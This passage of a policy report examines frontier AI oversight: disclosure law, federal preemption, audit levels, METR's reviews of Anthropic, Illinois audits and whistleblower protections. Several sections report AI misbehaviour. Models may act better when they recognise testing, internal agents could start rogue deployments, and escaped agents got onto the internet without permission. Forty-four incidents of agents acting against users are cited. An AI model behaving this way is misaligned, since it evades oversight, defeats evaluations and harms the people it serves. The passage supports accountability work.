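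Securities law can also require companies to disclose facts that have little to do with safety. A new model that doubled a company's expected revenue would be material even if it were harmless. The training delay that Anthropic described in its prospectus mattered to investors because a later model means later income. The company also told investors that its call to slow frontier development did not describe its own plans, which helped protect it from later claims that it had misled shareholders about its growth. The public could not learn from either statement how dangerous any particular model was.

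Timing limits these duties too. A company must include certain material facts in its prospectus, and buyers can sue if it leaves them out, often without proving intent to deceive. After the sale of shares, it has no general duty to announce every important fact as soon as it learns of it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company simply for staying silent, though they can sue if the silence makes something the company did say misleading.

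Listing shares brings in public shareholders, who have money at stake and the right to sue, whereas SB 53 gives the public no right to sue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that, apart from whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, only the Attorney General can take a company to court for breaking the law. A large shareholder lawsuit could cost a company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, so executives may check a prospectus more carefully than a safety framework. However, fear of such lawsuits can also lead them to disclose less.

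### The federal government and the states

President Trump has opposed state AI laws without replacing them. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome, including any that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order did not repeal SB 53, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

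The free-speech argument has some support in earlier cases. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A court might treat SB 53 differently, because the result of testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is closer to a fact about a product than to an opinion about controversial speech. A framework that explains which risks a company finds acceptable is harder to classify.

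Congress has more power than the president here, since a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, contains a revised preemption clause. A clause that displaced every state rule on how companies develop frontier models would end California's risk summaries and Illinois's audits, even if Congress put nothing similar in their place. Most state rules could continue if the clause displaced only those that conflicted with federal ones. A very broad clause might also give OpenAI a defence against California's lawsuit, although that case relies on general laws that apply to every business.

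Supporters of preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Cruz promised to try again. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a preemption law will probably need votes from both parties. States with their own laws have a reason to demand real federal duties in return for preemption.

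If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, so the new Congress will be deciding whether to override rules that companies in three states already have to follow.

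## Auditors, outside testers and whistleblowers

A law can make a company describe what it does with its internal models, but somebody still has to check the description. Take the invented company that said human experts reviewed 40 per cent of the changes to its training process. If it published every change so that outsiders could count the reviews, its rivals would learn its methods. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could instead draw 20 changes at random from the company's records. If the claim were true, about eight of them should show a human review, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be

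0.6^20 + 20 × 0.4 × 0.6^19 + 190 × 0.4^2 × 0.6^18 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 per cent. An auditor who found only two could tell the public that the claim was almost certainly false, without describing a single change.

Sampling works only if the log is complete. If the company left some changes out, the sample could not include them, and the auditor might never know.

### Who pays, what they see and who can stop

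*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such checks could work for the leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2, now runs an organisation that promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for groups that test models, so some of them would gain from more auditing.

An auditor paid by the company it audits may go easy on that company in the hope of more work, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm whose only clients were six frontier AI companies paying equal fees would get about 17 per cent from each, so every client would exceed that threshold. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find a way to pay auditors that doesn't go through the companies they audit.

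Access for auditors is easier to arrange than companies sometimes suggest. Before a merger, the buyer's lawyers often read the seller's secrets in a closed "clean room", and an AI auditor could likewise work on the company's premises or on a laptop that the company monitors. The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model to pass them. The test environment therefore has to keep each side from copying the other's material.

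The terms of an outside test also determine who can publish the results and who can call off the test. METR disclosed these terms for its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could remove confidential information about itself, and until it had approved the use of that information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone.

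Letting a company leave silently is a serious flaw, since the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave. METR also admitted that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions. A tester that takes no money from a company still faces this pressure if the company can deny it access next time.

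### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test of a model measures what the model can do or how it tends to behave. An audit of a company examines whether the company did what it claimed, and whether its security, staff and decision-making can control its models. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways that judging a company from one part of it can mislead. Testers may examine the flagship product while a research model with fewer safeguards runs on the internal network. The company may give a model new tools a week after the test. Its public service may be secure while the servers that store its weights are not. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the first problem, because a test of OpenAI's products with their normal safeguards would have revealed little about the research prototype.

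An audit that looks only at procedures, by contrast, can miss problems in the model itself. A company can hold every meeting and sign every form its policy requires and still have a model that behaves differently in tests than in use.

At the end of 2025 most outside testers had only what researchers call black-box access. Like ordinary customers, they could send a model requests and read its answers. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and gray-box access is somewhere between the two. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers could not ask the testers what they had done.

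### Government testers

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023. The institutes are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements with both companies. They tested abilities such as hacking and biological research, and published their results in general terms.

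Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no company could lawfully give its own staff. Brundage and colleagues report that a few projects with the institutes have given testers more than black-box access, including access to a model's written reasoning and internal documents. In one trial, Anthropic and the British institute used secure hardware that kept each side's material hidden from the other during the test. So far this method has worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

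When access is voluntary, a company can refuse a government just as it can refuse METR. A government may also want a powerful hacking model for its own spies, which gives it a reason to keep some results from the public. Its assessment is therefore more useful alongside an independent assessment than as a replacement for one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on sabotage in October 2025. According to METR (2025), Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, a critique by Anthropic's own staff, written answers and interviews with key employees. The reviewers could therefore compare the published argument with what people inside the company thought of it.

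METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR judged whether each removal had a good reason, whether that reason was fairly weighed against the public's interest, and whether the removal affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better, though Anthropic could have released part of one. It also noticed that a passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. California lets companies redact without approval, and an independent check on those redactions would look roughly like METR's review.

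METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". But it thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was weak, partly because the model might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. It also objected that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR's review mentioned methodological problems in one of Anthropic's experiments, which Anthropic had told METR about privately.

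A second, harsher review that spring, METR (2026), examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a field of research.

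In both reviews, METR based some of its confidence on the model's record in public use. It wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if customers had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model that is never released has no such record, so an auditor needs better evidence from inside the company to reach the same conclusion.

The four companies in METR's study gave it their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited written reasoning and information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months. The Decoder reports that the study also documented 44 incidents of agents acting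 against their users' intentions.

METR published the study in May 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission. This is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can identify a danger in advance. However, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July, which is evidence that a warning is not enough.

When METR returned to investigate the break-in, OpenAI set the terms, which limited the investigation's time and scope. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the investigators also had a technical problem. They used AI models to help read the agents' records, but METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. Auditors will need AI to read records of this size, so they will have to test their own tools as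 well as the company's models. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much it could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditors see and how much they trust the company. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

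| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Undisclosed models; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, full safety cases, records of decisions and computing use, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
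| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety discussions | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

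An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff had followed the release rules. An auditor would need at least AAL-3 to state that the company had no undisclosed large training runs. AAL-4 is meant to produce results that would convince even a hostile government, with a possible agreement between the United States and China in mind.

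They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and count METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments, so no audit can yet rule out that a determined company is hiding a model. Lower-level audits can still catch carelessness, which was the main problem in OpenAI's handling of its escaped agents.

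An audit also goes out of date. If a company changes a model every week, a report from March may be wrong by April. Brundage and colleagues want each verdict to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. Automatic monitoring would cover what changes daily, and auditors would return for a new training run or a serious incident.

### What the Illinois audit will check

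Illinois's yearly audit, due to start in January 2028, has no equivalent in California or New York, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, but the company can make the auditor read it on site and forbid copying. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the company substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act is unclear about whether state officials can see what the company redacts.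 One clause gives them access to the report subject to redactions, while another bars any unredacted copy they hold from public records.

The audit tests compliance rather than safety. Suppose a company's framework allows wide internal use of any model that commits sabotage in fewer than 5 per cent of tests, and a new model does so in 4 per cent. The auditor can check that the tests took place, that the figure is right and that managers applied the rule. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 5 per cent is a sensible limit. It also doesn't mention letting the auditor test the model or interview staff, both of which are part of an AAL-2 audit.

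Checking compliance still has some value, because a company can no longer quietly ignore the promises in its framework. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that companies consider the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company that followed this advice too eagerly could get an audit report that omits the most useful findings.

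California is regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. Two laws signed in September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who held major responsibility at the company for the matter being audited in the past 12 months. No company has to hire an auditor, though doing so may reduce its liability if its AI causes harm. The registration rules were due to apply from 2029, but the governor has brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The governor has also considered placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

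Cost would be a weak objection to audits from companies of this size. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above Illinois's $500 million threshold, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The maximum fine for a first failure to get an audit is about the same amount as that fee. The time an audit takes from senior security and research staff may be a bigger burden than the fee.

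Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, worried that California's two laws would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. Separate state systems would also raise costs if a company had to pay for a different audit in every state. Illinois partly addresses this by accepting compliance with a federal law if that law requires equivalent audits. OpenAI supported both Californian laws.

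### The right to warn

An employee may know about a test or a model that nobody mentioned to the auditors, who may then have no reason to look for it. This is why Brundage and colleagues include protected channels for employees, and even rewards for whistleblowers, in the highest levels of audit.

Former staff's freedom to speak out became an issue in May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, gave up equity to be free to criticise the company.

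In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of AI's dangers were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

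Booth (2025), writing in TIME, linked the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 to these employees' complaints. The law granted some of their requests but not the last one.

### Who the state laws protect

SB 53 gives its main protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are protected only for reporting violations of the law, including SB 53 itself. Illinois copied much of this, but its general whistleblower law is broader.

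| | California | Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can report a danger that breaks no law** | Covered employees, if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk | Covered employees on the same terms; any employee who in good faith sees a substantial and specific danger to health or safety |
| **Who can report a violation** | Any employee | Any employee |
| **Whom they can tell** | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate; other state agencies about violations | The same kinds of people, and the state's emergency management agency |
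| **Inside large companies** | An anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to the board | The same |
| **Telling the public** | No explicit protection | Unclear; one clause protects reports of violations of the AI law without naming a recipient |

The Institute for Law and AI found no explicit protection in SB 53 for public disclosure, even in an emergency. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the law more generously, saying that it bans confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. An employee who relied on that description and went to a newspaper could lose their job and the lawsuit that followed.

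The most common criticism is that SB 53 protects too few people. A product engineer who discovers a dangerous ability may not count as a covered employee. Contractors, whom companies often use to attack models in search of faults, generally have no protection, and neither do outside testing organisations. The danger must also threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in a single incident. For smaller dangers, covered employees are protected only if they report a broken law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing the law. By that account, companies could lawfully have punished many of the well-known insiders who have spoken out, because their jobs were not covered or they raised the alarm too early.

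The computing threshold excludes still more people. In January 2026 the Institute for Law and AI identified only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, publicly known to have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to cover them. If Anthropic had no model above the threshold at the time, its safety staff had only California's general whistleblower protection, however capable its models were.

The penalties are small too. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee can also sue, and the company then has to show it had another reason for the dismissal. Lawyers disagree about what the employee could win. The Institute for Law and AI expects damages to be available, while Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* argues that the statute is unclear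 and will lead to long, expensive cases.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticizes the whistleblower rules from the other side. It argues that they have serious side effects and notes that California already had significant general protections. A company might, for instance, respond to the new rights by telling fewer employees about its most sensitive work. That would be bad for safety, because the staff best placed to notice a fault would know less.

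### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes recent public statements in which all three expressed alarm about AI or criticised the company. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

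Korbak said OpenAI gave only one reason for the firing, verbally and without details: how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. Wang said the message to the remaining staff was that they could be next.

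OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The researchers had written to OpenAI's safety committee, asking it to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

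thezvi's later account shows little progress in establishing the facts. OpenAI had referred to a further breach of trust without describing it, or saying whether it had told the researchers what it was. Most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their version is more specific, and they have invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing. But they are also parties to the dispute, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal.

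If the three did pass on secrets outside the agreed channels, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, and companies would be less willing to let auditors in if they could not rely on their own staff to follow the rules. If they did not, OpenAI punished them for making an audit work by dismissing them. Either way, employees now have a reason to tell auditors as little as possible, and auditors who get guarded answers will miss what isn't written down.

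SB 53 protects reports to managers and officials but doesn't explicitly cover reports to an outside non-profit such as METR, even when an employee answers METR's questions at the company's request. Illinois's general whistleblower law comes closer, because it covers some disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer. A simpler remedy would be an audit contract that names the staff who may speak to the auditor, lists what they may share, and bars the company from punishing them for sharing it.

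An independent lawyer could settle this dispute with the same method used to check a company's secrets. The lawyer would read the messages between the researchers and METR, compare them with OpenAI's policies, and publish a verdict but not the messages.

### Leaks and protected disclosure

An employee who sees a danger can tell officials, who may act slowly or not at all, or a journalist, who can publish within days. The public learned of Claude Mythos Preview from a leak before Anthropic announced it, whereas a report to California's Attorney General might never become public. The Institute for Law and AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. These limits are a serious weakness when a danger could grow within weeks.

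Officials can check a whistleblower's claims more thoroughly than journalists can. They can demand the test records, question other staff and hear the company's explanation before deciding what happened. A journalist can compare several sources, but readers usually can't examine what the sources saw, as with the anonymous warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff that Mills reported in November 2026. An employee may also misread another team's test, and a published mistake is hard to correct if the evidence is confidential.

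A leak can also do damage that a confidential report does not. A document that describes how a model escaped its controls may help someone else's model do the same, and foreign governments can use leaked design secrets. Companies tend to respond to leaks by restricting what their staff can see. OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent a document about safety to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, but outsiders could not judge the case.

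Whistleblowers who use official channels can still be identified. SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and a company can often work out who wrote an anonymous internal report when only a few people knew the facts.

The signers of the 2024 letter wanted employees to try confidential routes first and go public only if those failed. The European Union's whistleblower directive follows a similar order, protecting people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or straight away if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. A similar American law could protect a warning but not the technical details behind it. Under such a law, an OpenAI employee could have told the public in June 2026 that agents were escaping and that the tests were continuing, without explaining how the agents got out.
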